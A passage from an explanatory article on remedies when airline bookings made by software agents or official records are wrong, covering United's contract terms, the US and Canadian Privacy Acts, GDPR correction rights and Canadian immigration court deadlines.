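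The ban puts travellers at risk even when the agent makes no mistake. According to Cross, United can cancel any reservation that an unauthorised agent made or changed. United Airlines' *Contract of Carriage Document* binds passengers when they buy a ticket, and under section 14, software can do the buying. A traveller could therefore be bound by a contract that forbids the way she entered it, and lose her seat on the flight she wanted. Cross doesn't report whether United would refund her fare.

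### When an agency's file is wrong

A person harmed by a wrong entry in an official file usually has no purchase to cancel. A benefit applicant whose income was misread, for example, needs the office to correct the figure, notify everyone who copied the wrong one, and reconsider its refusal. Different laws often govern these three remedies, and winning one doesn't guarantee the others.

The Privacy Act of 1974 lets a person see their file at a US federal agency and ask for a correction. The agency must acknowledge the request within ten working days, then promptly correct the record or explain its refusal. The person can appeal within the agency, add a statement of disagreement to the file, and sue in federal court, where a judge decides the matter afresh. If the agency corrects the record, it must also tell any recipients to whom it recorded sending the data. A court can award damages only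 if the agency acted intentionally or wilfully, so a software misreading would rarely qualify.

The Act covers only citizens and lawful permanent residents, which leaves out most people applying to immigrate. It also doesn't cover state or local offices, but a local authority that refuses someone a federal housing voucher must briefly state its reasons and offer an informal review, where the applicant could produce the original form.

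European law deals more directly with copies of inaccurate data. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, normally with an answer within a month. The organisation must then tell each recipient about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The regulation also restricts important decisions made solely by automated systems. That restriction would do little in a case like Kémy Adé's, where the department said a human officer had made the decision.

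Canada's Privacy Act also allows people to request corrections. If a department refuses to make the correction, the person can have a note of the request attached to the file. The person can also require the department to notify bodies that received the information in the previous two years for use in an official decision, and any government bodies among them must update their copies. Correcting the file doesn't reverse a decision to refuse an application, but the applicant can ask the department to reconsider, as Adé did, or ask the Federal Court for permission to challenge the decision.

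An applicant has 15 days to go to court over an immigration matter that arose in Canada, but a department has 30 days to answer a request for her file and can extend that deadline. She may therefore have to start the case before she has seen where the false statement came from. Asking for reconsideration doesn't automatically pause the 15-day deadline, so it is safer to go to court at the same time.

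The court asks whether the decision was reasonable. If the officer attributed the wrong job to the applicant, the officer probably misunderstood the evidence badly enough for the decision to fail that test. Even if it fails, the court would normally send the application to another officer instead of granting residence itself. That officer may read the same file, so the applicant should also have the false job description corrected.
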